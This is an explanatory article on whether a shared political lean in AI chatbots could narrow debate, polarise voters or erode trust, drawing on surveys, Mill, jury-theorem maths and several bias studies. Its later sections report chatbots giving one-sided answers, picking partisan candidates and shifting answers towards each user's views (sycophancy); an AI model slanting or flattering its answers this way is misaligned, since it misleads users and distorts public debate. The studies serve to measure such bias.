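# Do politically slanted AI chatbots threaten viewpoint diversity, social cohesion and public trust?

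## What is the worry about chatbots that share one political outlook?

An AI chatbot is a conversational product built on a large language model, a program that generates text. OpenAI's ChatGPT is the most widely used in the United States, and its rivals include Google's Gemini, Microsoft's Copilot, Meta AI, xAI's Grok and Anthropic's Claude. Developers first train the model to predict the next word in a vast collection of writing. In the next stage, called post-training, human raters or automated systems score the model's answers, and the developer adjusts the model to produce more answers like those that scored well. Post-training strongly influences whether a chatbot gives an opinion on a contested question, declines to give one, or presents both sides.

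People ask chatbots about politics along with everything else. *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, from the Washington think tank Brookings, says that chatbots have historically skewed liberal. Critics argue that if the answers millions of people receive share one slant, they could narrow the range of views, deepen the hostility between parties and make whichever side feels slighted trust AI less. Others reply that moderate answers shared by everyone might calm politics, or that the slant and its effects are smaller than the critics suppose.

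### The terms of the argument

To show that a chatbot leans politically, a critic has to look at its default answers, which are the ones it gives when the user has disclosed nothing about themselves and given no political instructions. Users often do give instructions. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Taylor, a self-described liberal Democrat, asked Claude for links to well-regarded progressive groups and for strategic voting options. She wanted to keep Spencer Pratt, a Republican, out of the top two in a mayoral primary, and Claude advised her to vote for the incumbent, Karen Bass, over Nithya Raman, a city council member. This advice reveals little about Claude's own politics, because Taylor had supplied the goal.

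Political lean is a model's consistent tendency to favour one political side in its answers, as measured by a stated test. A single slanted reply proves little, since the same model can answer the same question differently on a second try. The test must be stated because "favour" has no definite meaning until a researcher explains how to score it. Perceived lean is the lean that people attribute to a chatbot, whether or not a test finds it.

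Agreement on facts is different from a shared political lean. If every chatbot gives the same unemployment rate, no party has gained an unfair advantage, even when the rate makes the government look bad. Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx (2026), in *DeliberationBench*, make a similar point about influence: a user who changes her mind because a model explained the details of a complex policy may be better off for it. They propose judging a chatbot's influence against deliberative polls, in which a random sample of citizens reads balanced material, argues in small groups, questions experts and answers the same survey before and after. This standard is attractive because people can accept it without first agreeing on which way opinion should move. It doesn't settle every case, and much of the dispute over chatbots is about where to draw the line between informing someone and slanting the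 information.

Viewpoint diversity is the range of positions and arguments that people encounter, hold or express. Ideological polarisation is the distance between political groups' positions on issues, which Hewitt and colleagues measure as the gap between the average Democratic and the average Republican opinion. On a scale from 0 to 10, if Democrats average 7 on a carbon tax and Republicans 4, the gap is 3. Affective polarisation is dislike and distrust of people who support the other party. The two kinds of polarisation can change separately. For example, partisans may come to agree on a tax but still dislike each other. Trust here means people's willingness to rely on AI systems' answers and on the companies that build those systems.

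### How many people ask chatbots about politics

About half of US adults (49%) now use chatbots, and 24% use them daily, according to *Americans and AI 2026* (Pew Research Center, 2026), which is based on a February survey of 5,119 people. In 2024 the figure was 33%, though Pew worded the question a little differently then. ChatGPT is by far the most popular, used by 44% of adults (well over 100 million people), compared with 24% for Gemini, 17% for Copilot, 14% for Meta AI, 8% for Grok and 6% for Claude. The survey's full tables (Pew Research Center, 2026) show almost no difference by party, with chatbots used by 49% of Republicans and people who lean Republican and 50% of those on the Democratic side. The difference by age is much larger: 66% of adults under 30 use chatbots, compared with 23% of those 65 and over. A slant in the leading products would therefore reach similar shares of both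 parties' supporters, but a much larger share of young adults than of older ones.

Far fewer people report using chatbots for elections, though estimates vary widely. Van Green (2026), in *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, reported 8% of adults in a Pew survey from mid-October, shortly before the midterms. Labow (2026), in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, reported 21% in a late-September poll by the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC. The National Conference on Citizenship (NCoC), a civic nonprofit, and the Carter Center found 40%. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), by the Algorithms+Elections Project, a research group at Princeton, cites the 8% and 40% figures as the ends of a range and attributes the gap to how pollsters ask the question.

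That explanation is mostly right. The margins of error are 1.5 percentage points for Pew and 2.9 for AP-NORC, far too small for chance to explain the difference between 8% and 21%.

Tense accounts for some of the gap. Pew counted adults who said they *are using* chatbots for information about the 2026 elections. AP-NORC counted those who "have used or plan to use" AI to learn about a candidate or a ballot issue, and plans are easy to declare. The newsletter caucusai (2026), in *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, found 15% of registered voters planning in May to seek political information from chatbots, nearly twice the share of adults who told Pew in October that they were doing so. (Registered voters are a more politically engaged group than adults at large, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.)

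The surveys also asked about different things. Pew asked about chatbots, while AP-NORC asked about AI, a wider category that can include the machine-written summaries at the top of search results. Pew's February survey found that 60% of adults read those summaries. Someone who had read one about a Senate candidate could truthfully answer yes to AP-NORC and no to Pew. The newsletter anchorchange reports that one in five adults in Britain used chatbots or AI search services for election information. Even more people would answer yes if asked whether they had ever used any AI tool for anything connected with an election, and such a question is the most likely way to get a figure like 40%.

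The share of people who use chatbots for election information also depends on whether one counts everyone or only chatbot users. Pew's 8% of all adults is 15% of chatbot users, as the local news site Fingerlakes1.com reported from the survey's full results in *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026). Similarly, in a survey of 2,499 people around Britain's 2024 general election, the government's AI Security Institute found that 32% of chatbot users, equal to 13% of eligible voters, had sought information directly relevant to their vote.

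People also use chatbots for some election purposes more than others. Among Pew's election users, 76% looked for candidates' positions, 71% checked something they had heard elsewhere, and 40% wanted suggestions about how to choose whom to vote for. Because election users are 8% of adults, those who wanted suggestions are about 3% of adults. In AP-NORC's nearest equivalent, 10% have used or plan to use AI to decide whom to vote for.

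Pew's 8% is the most carefully defined of these estimates of how many voters consult a chatbot about an election, since it covers a named tool, a named election and present behaviour. It is too low as a measure of who might encounter a political slant, because it excludes people who ask about political topics without seeking election information, such as a student asking about rent control or a worker asking how tariffs affect prices. Pew found that 42% of adults use chatbots to search for information and 13% use them to get news. The share who receive politically relevant answers is probably between the 8% and the 49% who use chatbots at all, but none of these surveys gives an exact figure.

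### One answer in place of many sources

States United's *AI and Elections* (2026) observes that Americans now routinely ask AI what they once asked a librarian, an election office or a search engine. A search engine returns a list of sources, so readers can see who published what, may notice that the headlines disagree, and can choose among them. A chatbot gives "a single, fluent answer", in the words of the AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*. By the time readers see that answer, the chatbot has already selected which arguments to include, which to put first and which to qualify. Readers could still check the answer, but Brookings cites research finding that people click on fewer links when a search produces an AI summary.

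The institute's own experiments are somewhat reassuring. Its researchers had 2,858 people in the UK rate true and false claims about immigration, climate change, criminal justice and vaccines, research two of the four topics with either a chatbot or a search engine, and then rate the claims again. Belief in the true claims rose and belief in the false ones fell, and these changes were almost exactly the same size with either tool. This is good evidence against the fear that chatbots leave voters misinformed. It is less relevant to the fear that chatbots narrow the range of views people encounter, because people can learn true facts from a source that omits many of the arguments.

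A single newspaper may be far more partisan than any chatbot, yet a market with many owners can produce a fairly even spread of views. Suppose ten papers have equal readerships, and five slant two points to the left on some scale while the other five slant two points to the right. Every reader gets a slanted paper, but the average slant is zero and both sides' arguments stay in print. If ten chatbots all slant two points to the left, the average is two points to the left, and adding an eleventh of the same kind would not change it. Competition cancels out slants only when they differ, so the worry depends less on how many chatbots there are than on whether they slant in the same direction.

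The contrast between chatbots and earlier sources of information is easy to exaggerate. Many towns have had only one newspaper, and one company's formula for ranking search results already decides what most people read first. Chatbots increase the control that search engines had already given a single company over what people read.

### Who is worried, and about what

According to Brookings, political slant in generative AI first drew wide public attention when Gemini produced historically inaccurate pictures of Nazis, America's founders and nineteenth-century senators, possibly because Google had overcorrected for racial bias. Conservatives took the pictures as proof of a "woke" agenda in the technology industry, and the Trump administration later issued an order against "woke AI" in federal purchasing. While the right mostly objects to the slant chatbots already have, the left mostly worries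 about the slant they might acquire under pressure, because technology companies have grown close to that administration. Brookings lists Mark Zuckerberg's public apology for "too much censorship" at Meta, the plaque with a gold base that Apple's Tim Cook gave the president, and Amazon's $40 million licence fee for a documentary about Melania Trump. Hewitt and colleagues find that each side fears the other will gain undue influence through how particular models behave.

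Of the three harms that recur in these complaints, the loss of viewpoint diversity follows most directly from chatbots giving a single answer. If most people consult a few similar models, they may no longer encounter the arguments those models leave out. Conservatives worry that the missing arguments are their own. Liberals have a similar fear that if a handful of companies gave in to a government, they could distort a large part of public information.

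Brookings researchers are most concerned about division, and warn that the chatbot market could split along party lines. Conservative social media companies already offer alternatives, including Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. This fear partly conflicts with the previous one, that a country risks uniformity if everybody uses the same few chatbots. Uniformity and separation by party cannot both happen in full.

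The remaining harm is a loss of trust in AI itself, which Brookings expects whether chatbots keep a liberal slant or developers tilt them to the right to please officials. Pew's surveys offer some evidence that trust in AI companies can quickly become partisan. In 2024, 60% of Republicans and 59% of Democrats had little or no confidence in US companies to develop and use AI responsibly. By 2026, the share had fallen to 53% among Republicans and risen to 65% among Democrats. Pew did not ask about political slant, so the shift may reflect opinions of the companies' owners more than of their chatbots.

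### Four links in the chain

For a shared lean to do the damage that critics fear, four things have to be true:

1. The main chatbots share a lean.
2. The lean reaches ordinary users.
3. It changes what those users think or say.
4. The changes add up across society.

Evidence for one of these does little to support the others. A model may pick left-wing options on a political questionnaire and still give even-handed replies to the questions people usually ask, or adjust its replies to what it has stored about the user. A slanted reply may not persuade the reader. A reader whose views do shift a little may shift back the next day, or hear the opposite view from a relative.

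The change in a population's average opinion is roughly the share of people who receive slanted answers multiplied by the average shift among them. Suppose, for illustration, that slanted answers move the people who read them by two points on a 100-point scale. National opinion would then move by 0.16 of a point if the answers reached Pew's 8%, and by about one point if they reached the 49% who use chatbots at all. A one-point shift can decide a close election if it lasts and nothing offsets it.

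Trust is the exception to the chain, because people can lose trust in chatbots without ever receiving a slanted answer. A viral screenshot or a politician's speech can be enough to convince them that the answers are slanted.

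## How could one shared lean narrow debate, divide people or lower trust?

In *On Liberty* (1859), the English philosopher John Stuart Mill gave four reasons for keeping many views in circulation and letting people dispute any opinion. An unpopular opinion may be true. If it is mostly false, it may still contain some truth that the popular one lacks. Even a wholly true opinion becomes a prejudice if nobody contests it, because people forget the reasons for it. In time they also forget what it means, and repeat it without it affecting what they do.

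Much of Mill's argument against censorship concerns what people hear, so it also applies to a chatbot with a political lean, even though the chatbot censors nobody. Conservatives can still publish whatever a left-leaning chatbot leaves out, but a voter who never hears the case against rent control is equally ignorant of it whether a government banned it or a chatbot omitted it. Later in *On Liberty*, Mill wrote that he feared the quiet suppression of half the truth more than violent conflict between its parts.

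He also set limits on the argument. In mathematics, he wrote, all the argument is on one side, and he expected the number of settled truths to grow as knowledge improved. He regretted only that people would lose the practice of defending them. By his reasoning, chatbots do little damage when they agree on settled facts, but they might do a good deal if they all agree on how generous unemployment benefits should be.

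### Can a chatbot stand in for an opponent?

In *On Liberty*, Mill argued that to do justice to opposing arguments, people must hear them from "persons who actually believe them; who defend them in earnest", and not just from their own teachers, who supply the refutations as well. Believers know the most persuasive version of their case, and they can object when someone answers it too easily. Anyone can get the other side's case from a chatbot within seconds, but Mill's standard was more demanding than that.

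Suppose a supporter of rent control asks a chatbot for the case against it. It gives her four points about reduced building and poor maintenance, each with a qualification. A landlord or a sceptical economist would have told her which point matters most, challenged her replies and refused to let her change the subject. The chatbot's summary fails Mill's test that arguments should come from people who believe them, and it may also fail his test that they be persuasive. In *Argument Collapse* (2026), models that received only a debate question tended to repeat the same main argument and to take weaker stances than human essayists. If the chatbot also leans towards rent control, she is close to hearing the opposing case from a teacher on her own side, which Mill warned was not enough.

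However, Mill thought that where real opponents are missing, people should imagine them and give them the best arguments that a skilful devil's advocate could invent. He also wished for "some contrivance" that would press difficulties on a learner as an eager opponent would. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (Hohnen-Ford, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to build one, a prototype called CONSIDER that is based on Mill's argument. The user states a view on a subject such as abortion, gives reasons for it and confirms a summary. A model then writes a profile of a realistic opponent, with core values and commitments that the opponent won't give up, and another model argues from that profile. Fixing the opponent's position in advance guards against sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they are likely to want to hear. Without the profile,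 the opponent might gradually adopt the user's framing of the issue.

CONSIDER's designers have not yet run the experiments to test whether it helps people understand their opponents. Sixteen experts tried it in February 2026, and the risks that emerged include that users could come to prefer it to arguing with people, or harden their views when challenged. The most relevant risk here is that the opposing views could look diverse but come from a narrow range of moral outlooks. If one model with one lean plays every user's opponent, those opponents will all have the same blind spots.

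A summary on request therefore falls short of Mill's standard, while a chatbot instructed to argue the other side comes closer to his fallback. Either may still be better than what many people have now. As Hohnen-Ford and colleagues note, people often avoid political arguments because they can damage friendships and reputations. Even a bland version of the opposing case helps someone who would otherwise never hear it, but people who used to hear it from a colleague or a rival newspaper are worse off if they now ask a chatbot instead.

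### Why a crowd needs independent mistakes

Another argument for diversity comes from the jury theorem, a mathematical result that the Marquis de Condorcet proved in 1785. It concerns a group voting between two answers, one of which is correct. If the voters are equally competent, each is more likely than not to be right, and their mistakes are independent, then the majority's chance of being right rises toward 100% as the group grows.

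Suppose 101 voters are each right 60% of the time and their mistakes are unrelated. On average, about 61 of them vote correctly. The majority is wrong only if 50 or fewer do, which happens about 2% of the time. Now suppose all 101 copy one source that is right 90% of the time. Each voter is right more often than before, but the majority is now wrong whenever the source is, so the group's error rate rises from about 2% to 10%.

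Few people copy everything. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) uses a standard model in which each voter copies an "opinion leader" with some probability and otherwise relies on private judgement. For a large crowd whose private judgement is right 60% of the time, the paper's threshold works out at one in six. The crowd can overrule a mistaken leader if less than a sixth of the votes are copies, but above that it follows the leader into error. This is because, when the leader is wrong, the only correct votes come from people who didn't copy, and 60% of five-sixths is exactly half.

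If 101 voters have a leader who is right 90% of the time and they copy that leader a tenth of the time, the majority is right about 98% of the time, almost as often as if nobody copied. If they copy half the time, the majority is right 90% of the time, no more often than if they always copied. Pew's figure for election use, 8%, is below one in six, while its figure for any chatbot use, 49%, is far above it. Users don't adopt every answer they read, so the real rate of copying must be lower than either figure.

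The 98% is also too generous a baseline, because people already share sources. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains that even voters who never speak to one another may see the same evidence, use the same concepts and trust the same methods, so whatever misleads one of them is likely to mislead others. A secret ballot doesn't prevent this. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) call voter independence "notoriously violated", and prove a more modest theorem under which large crowds can err but still do better than small groups. Voters were never fully independent, but chatbots can make them less so.

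Relying on a shared source is not a fault in itself, since a good one can beat poor independent ones. If the 101 voters are each right only 51% of the time, their majority is right about 58% of the time, so they would do far better to copy the source that is right 90% of the time. If each is right 45% of the time, combining their independent votes makes things worse, because the majority is right only about 16% of the time. Marchal, Chan and colleagues point out in *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) that nobody has the time or ability to master every subject, so everyone depends on the testimony of others, such as scientists and journalists.

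This reply is convincing for ordinary factual errors but less so for a political lean. Two chatbots can each answer 90 of 100 factual questions correctly and still affect voters differently. If one chatbot's ten mistakes fall at random, some will favor the left and others the right, and a voter's overall impression of the parties may be roughly balanced. If the other's ten mistakes all favor the left, the voter will misjudge the parties as well as the ten questions.

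The theorem also requires a question with a correct answer, such as whether a tariff will raise prices. Political choices often depend on values, and a question like how much growth a country should give up for greater equality may not have a correct answer, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers disagree about this. On questions of value, the case for diversity has to rest on Mill's argument or on the democratic principle that a few companies should not settle such questions for everybody.

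A careful user might ask several chatbots in the hope of getting independent answers. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026) analyse this case in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*. By their formula, if three advisers are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a unanimous verdict is right about 93% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, they always agree, and their unanimous verdict is right only 70% of the time. The user sees three matching answers in both cases and can't tell whether the advisers' errors are independent. Even good advisers should sometimes disagree. If twenty independent advisers are each right 90% of the time, at least two will dissent about 61% of the time, even though the majority is almost never wrong. When rival chatbots hardly ever disagree on difficult questions, the questions may have been easier than they looked,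 but the chatbots may also share their errors.

### A simple model of the gap between parties

The jury theorem concerns accuracy. To see what a shared lean does to polarisation, it helps to put opinions on a line from −1 (far left) to +1 (far right) and assume that people move a little towards whatever they hear. Someone with opinion *x* who listens to a chatbot with position *m* ends up at

(1 − *w*)*x* + *wm*

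where *w* is the weight the person gives the chatbot. The Financial Times has used the same averaging rule in a simulation.

Suppose two groups of equal size are at −0.4 and +0.4, and *w* is 0.1 for everyone who listens. A chatbot at −0.1 moves the left-wing group to 0.9 × (−0.4) + 0.1 × (−0.1) = −0.37. The table shows the result of one round of listening in several situations.

| Who listens to what | Left group | Right group | Gap | Average |
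|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody listens | −0.40 | +0.40 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Both groups, one chatbot at −0.1 | −0.37 | +0.35 | 0.72 | −0.01 |
| Left group only, chatbot at −0.1 | −0.37 | +0.40 | 0.77 | +0.015 |
| Each group its own, at −0.7 and +0.7 | −0.43 | +0.43 | 0.86 | 0 |
| Each group its own, at −0.3 and +0.3 | −0.39 | +0.39 | 0.78 | 0 |

The shared chatbot leans left, but it still brings the parties closer together. Both groups move a tenth of the way to the same point, so the gap shrinks by a tenth wherever that point is. A chatbot at −0.9 would also cut the gap to 0.72, but it would move the average further left, to −0.09 instead of −0.01. In this model, critics have good reason to object that a shared lean favours one side, but not that the lean itself drives the parties apart.

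The same pull also shrinks differences within each party by a tenth, so a maverick Democrat ends up closer to other Democrats as well as to Republicans. In this model, one lean can therefore reduce both polarisation and viewpoint diversity. The loss of diversity would compound if people absorbed language models' ideas into their own writing and passed them on, as Sourati, Ziabari and Dehghani (2025) argue in *The Homogenizing Effect of Large Language Models on Human Expression and Thought*.

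A smaller gap isn't always progress, either. Hohnen-Ford and colleagues point out that someone who moves from 7 to 4 on an immigration scale after talking to a chatbot may have reconsidered the issue, or may have been tired or deferential. The averaging rule also covers only ideological polarisation, not affective polarisation.

In the one-sided case, where only the left listens to the left-leaning chatbot, the average moves slightly to the right. This happens because the chatbot is to the left of the country but to the right of its audience, so it moderates their views. Predicting a chatbot's effect therefore requires comparing its position with that of its users, since a comparison with the national average can predict a shift in the wrong direction.

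In this model, rival chatbots widen the gap between the parties only if they are more extreme than their audiences. Chatbots at −0.7 and +0.7 pull each party outwards. Chatbots at −0.3 and +0.3 are partisan but milder than their users, and they narrow the gap from 0.80 to 0.78. A shared chatbot would narrow it more and, if people listened repeatedly, would eventually close it, while the mild rivals would leave it at 0.6, the distance between the two chatbots. Both kinds of rivalry also make opinion within each party more uniform, so the more extreme rivals could leave a country with two parties that are further apart and less varied internally.

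*Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) describes a similar trade-off in the meaning of words. Terms such as "fairness" and "hate speech" have several legitimate readings. If one model gives everybody the same reading, the other readings may drop out of use without anyone arguing against them. But if models with different politics give different audiences different readings, people may lose the common vocabulary they need for an argument.

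### What the model leaves out

People have their own convictions and talk to each other, so endless repetition would not bring every user of a shared chatbot to exactly −0.1, as the averaging rule implies. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, 2026) uses a more realistic version of the rule that accounts for both. In its model, people give some weight to their original opinion and the rest to the average of the opinions they see their contacts express. An AI system edits the contacts' messages, moving each one part of the way towards a fixed position. The paper compares this system to an "invisible neighbor" who influences everyone and whose opinion never changes.

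Stubbornness stops opinions from collapsing to a point, but conversation can amplify the AI's pull. A slightly shifted post shifts its readers, and the system then shifts their posts in turn. If everyone has stubbornness *s*, influence between people is balanced, and the AI moves each message a fraction *a* of the way to its own position, the final change in average opinion is the one-off change multiplied by

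(1 − *s*) / (*s* + (1 − *s*)*a*).

With *a* = 0.1, the multiplier is about 1.9 when *s* = 0.3 and about 4.7 when *s* = 0.1. In simulations on a real Twitter network of about 80,000 users, with the AI editing the posts of 60% of them, the average opinion shifted by up to 8.9 times the one-off bias. However, the users' opinions were simulated, and a chatbot that answers questions in private does not rewrite what users later say to their friends. The result suggests that a small effect on individuals could grow as it spreads through a network.

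An experiment gives a more direct reason for caution about the averaging rule. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans talk to one of six chatbots. Most discussed policy proposals, while a control group discussed travel. Those who discussed American political issues ended up an average of nearly one point from where they had started on a 0-to-10 scale. If everyone had moved towards one shared position, the gap between Democrats and Republicans should have shrunk, but it changed by +0.03, which is indistinguishable from zero. In the deliberative polls on the same proposals, where citizens argued with each other, the gap fell by 0.31.

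One possible explanation is that a chatbot has no single *m*. If it shifts its answers toward each user's views, a Democrat and a Republican using the same product will get different answers, each close to the user's own position. The rule then predicts almost no change in the gap. The chatbots would also narrow the range of opinion less than their common default answers suggest.

### How distrust changes the result

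The weight *w* depends partly on trust. If everyone became suspicious of the shared chatbot and *w* fell from 0.1 to 0.02, the gap would narrow only to 0.784 and the average would move by only 0.002. Such distrust protects diversity by limiting the chatbot's influence on opinion. To this extent, the three harms that critics fear work against each other.

However, distrust only partly protects readers from an opposing chatbot. How far a chatbot moves a reader depends on the distance between their views as well as the weight she gives it, and an opposing chatbot is further away. Suppose a reader at +0.4 gives a weight of 0.1 to a friendly chatbot at +0.3, and half that weight to an opposing one at −0.4. The friendly chatbot moves her by 0.01 and the opposing one by 0.04. This fits the findings of *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), where participants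 trusted an opposing chatbot less than the other chatbots but changed their opinions more after talking to it.

Strong distrust could even push people away from the chatbot's position. Mill conceded that free debate often makes sectarian feeling worse, because partisans reject a truth more violently when their opponents proclaim it. He expected calmer bystanders to benefit. In the averaging rule, a negative *w* represents this backlash. If the chatbot's position is −0.1, and the left gives it a weight of 0.1 while the right gives it a weight of −0.1, the left ends up at −0.37 and the right at +0.45, so the gap grows from 0.80 to 0.82. A shared lean can therefore divide people without any rival chatbots, but only if one side reacts against it about as strongly as the other side accepts it.

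People who distrust a chatbot may also switch to a competitor they find more agreeable, and the gap between groups then depends on how extreme that competitor is. If conservatives leave a chatbot at −0.1 for one at +0.3 and liberals stay, liberals end up at −0.37 and conservatives at +0.39. The gap of 0.76 is wider than the 0.72 they would have reached by sharing a chatbot, but narrower than the 0.80 they started with.

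Whether lower trust is harmful depends on what people stop trusting. A voter who is right 60% of the time loses a lot of accuracy by ignoring a source that is right 90% of the time, but loses nothing by ignoring one that is right 50% of the time. Marchal and colleagues tie justified trust to properties that outsiders can check, including whether a system is demonstrably competent and whether people can test its claims and show when they are false. By that standard, the harmful case is an accurate chatbot losing half its audience because of a real or imagined lean on questions those people never asked it.

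## Do the main chatbots share one political lean?

Most chatbots that researchers have tested lean left by American standards, but the size of the lean depends heavily on the method of measurement. Researchers usually give a model a political quiz, have people rate its answers to open questions, or make it choose between candidates.

### Political quizzes

People who take the Political Compass Test rate how strongly they agree with 62 statements, such as that national pride is foolish because nobody chooses where they are born. Their answers place them on an economic scale and a social one. In late 2025, researchers at Brookings gave this test and a 16-question Pew quiz to seven chatbots. Five were mainstream products (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta's Llama), and the other two were Gab's Arya and Truth Social's Truth Search. The researchers asked each question three times and kept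 the most common answer. If a chatbot refused to choose, they repeated the instruction up to five times.

The mainstream chatbots that answered the test questions scored mostly on the left. Gemini refused to answer throughout, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused far more often than the previous version. Grok had moved clearly to the right on the Political Compass since an earlier researcher tested it, yet Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal".

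A conservative brand is poor evidence that a chatbot is conservative. Gab did build a conservative model, Arya, which scored further right than any other chatbot. However, Arya changed its answer between tries on 42.5% of the questions, which is hidden when only the most common answer is kept. Truth Social's chatbot, Truth Search, scored left of centre on both quizzes, and Pew's quiz placed it in the "outsider left", even though the only sources it cited were a handful of conservative outlets. It runs on Perplexity, an AI search engine, and Truth Social seems to have changed its sources without changing its views.

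Quizzes are easy to run and repeat, which makes them useful for tracking a model over time. But in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, Rozado (2025) points out that a quiz may be badly calibrated and that real users don't make chatbots pick from a list of options. He instead combines four methods, one of which compares the wording of AI text with the language of Republican and Democratic members of Congress.

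Refusals also make a chatbot's political lean harder to measure. When a chatbot declines to pick an option, the refusal is its default answer, and a researcher who insists five times is no longer measuring that default. When asked in Pew's quiz to rate each party from 0 to 100, nearly every chatbot refused or gave both parties 50, but Arya gave the Democrats 20 and the Republicans 70.

### Ratings by the public

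To test chatbots in a way closer to ordinary use, Sean Westwood of Dartmouth College and Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall of Stanford put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies (Harrison, 2025, *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics*). The questions covered topics such as school vouchers, birthright citizenship and the death penalty. Members of the public compared the answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* reports that 10,007 Americans made 180,126 judgements, or 18 each.

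On 18 of the 30 questions, raters saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats perceived a weaker one in the models of seven. The Democrats' ratings are stronger evidence, because Democrats had no partisan motive to complain of a slant towards their own side.

The slant varied widely by company. Raters saw the strongest slant in OpenAI's models, followed by those of Elon Musk's company xAI. The slant they saw in OpenAI's models was four times as strong as in Google's. On average, Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral. Harrison gives the death penalty as an example. An answer from a model made by the Chinese company Alibaba argued for abolition because the death penalty allows no second chance, and did not mention victims' families or deterrence. Raters saw this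 answer as left-leaning. A Google model's answer gave strong arguments from both sides and noted that states remain divided.

The researchers also tested an instruction to be neutral. Raters, especially Republicans, perceived less slant in the resulting answers and liked them better. The answers also contained more words such as "complex" and "balance". Since a short instruction reduced the perceived slant, the lean depends partly on the defaults a company sets.

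In *AI's Political Architecture*, Hall reports a later run on the major models available by late summer 2025. Raters scored all of them except Gemini as noticeably left-leaning, with Grok furthest left. The raters couldn't see the models' names, so Musk's campaign against "woke" AI could not have influenced their scores.

These ratings measure perceived lean, so they can't show whether an answer is fair. An accurate statement about climate change may strike many readers as partisan, and Hall accepts that answers users see as neutral may not be factually correct. The ratings also depend on who the raters are, and a Danish panel would probably have put the centre somewhere else.

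AI companies have their own tests for political bias, which use a model to judge the answers. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* describes a test with about 500 prompts on 100 topics, including some prompts that are deliberately slanted. The company found its models nearly objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts and moderately biased on emotionally charged ones. Hall objects that companies shouldn't grade themselves, and that models' ratings of political slant often differ from Americans' ratings.

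### The Washington Post's test

The Washington Post used a simpler measure in its June 2026 test. Its reporters asked six models political questions and recorded whether each reply contained only left-leaning arguments, only right-leaning ones, or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* gives the share of left-only replies as 80% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8, 40% for Grok 4.3 and 7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini presented both sides in the other 93%. Grok gave more right-only replies than any other model, but it gave left-only replies more often.

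Much of that 80% came from the Post's instructions to write no more than 30 words at a ninth-grade level, which left little room to present a second side. *Does ChatGPT really have a strong left wing bias*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, describes a rerun on two of the models, with the restrictions removed one at a time. The last step also dropped "fringe" questions, such as whether the United States should conquer territory for resources. It kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

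| Share of replies with only left-leaning arguments | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's result | 80.0% | 43.3% |
| Rerun without the word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| Rerun without any added instructions | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| The same, without fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

The critique is persuasive about one-sided replies, which are much rarer when users ask normally. But a chatbot can mention both sides and still favour one, so the critic had two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, score the replies again for overall leaning. By that measure, 67.4% of GPT-5.5's replies were at least somewhat left of centre, though only 10.5% were solidly left. Of Claude's replies, 81.1% were even-handed and 15.8% were centre-left.

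The overall leanings are less certain than the figures in the table. The critic had the two judges check each other and read a sample of the replies, but Hall's finding that models and people often disagree about slant applies here too, and two models that agree may be making the same mistake. Still, GPT-5.5 leaned left in both the Post's original and the rerun, and Claude did so less.

### Scores from role-play

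Some researchers suspect that direct questions only reveal how well a company has taught its model to sound neutral. To get past this, Khetan and Khetan (2026), in *PoliticsBench*, put eight models through 20 role-play scenarios about matters such as a minimum-wage rise or a halfway house in the neighbourhood. In each scenario the pressure to take a side grew over four stages. Three models, including the Grok and Claude versions that were themselves on test, scored the replies for ten traits, and a formula combined the traits into a number from −100 (right) to +100 (left). Seven models averaged between 25 and 39. Grok 4.1 averaged −7.8, which is not statistically distinguishable from zero. (The paper also gives −17.8 and −22.7 for Grok, so the exact figure deserves little weight.)

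The formula skews these results. It counts "nuanced pragmatism" as a left-wing trait and "moral certainty" as a right-wing one, so a chatbot that hedges scores as left-leaning on any topic. As a check, Khetan and Khetan gave the judges a reply written to be balanced, and it scored 15.5. If that is the true centre, the seven models sit 9 to 23 points to the left of it and Grok sits 23 points to the right, about as far out as the most left-leaning model. One reply is a weak basis for moving the centre, but it shows how much the results depend on where a test sets its zero point.

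### Forced choices between candidates

In October 2026 Convovo, a research studio led by the Cornell professor Tapan Parikh, asked Grok 4.7 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in the midterm elections, and told them to name one candidate without hedging. According to Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, Grok chose the Republican in 92% of its answers and GPT chose the Democrat in 97%. The two models picked the same candidate in fewer than one race in ten.

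The two percentages above leave out refusals. *AI也有政黨傾向？* (林, 2026) uses Convovo's public data, which cover 479 races with three attempts at each, or 1,437 responses per model. GPT refused 313 times and chose a Democrat 1,082 times, or in 75% of all its responses. Grok refused 375 times and chose a Republican 952 times, or in 66%.

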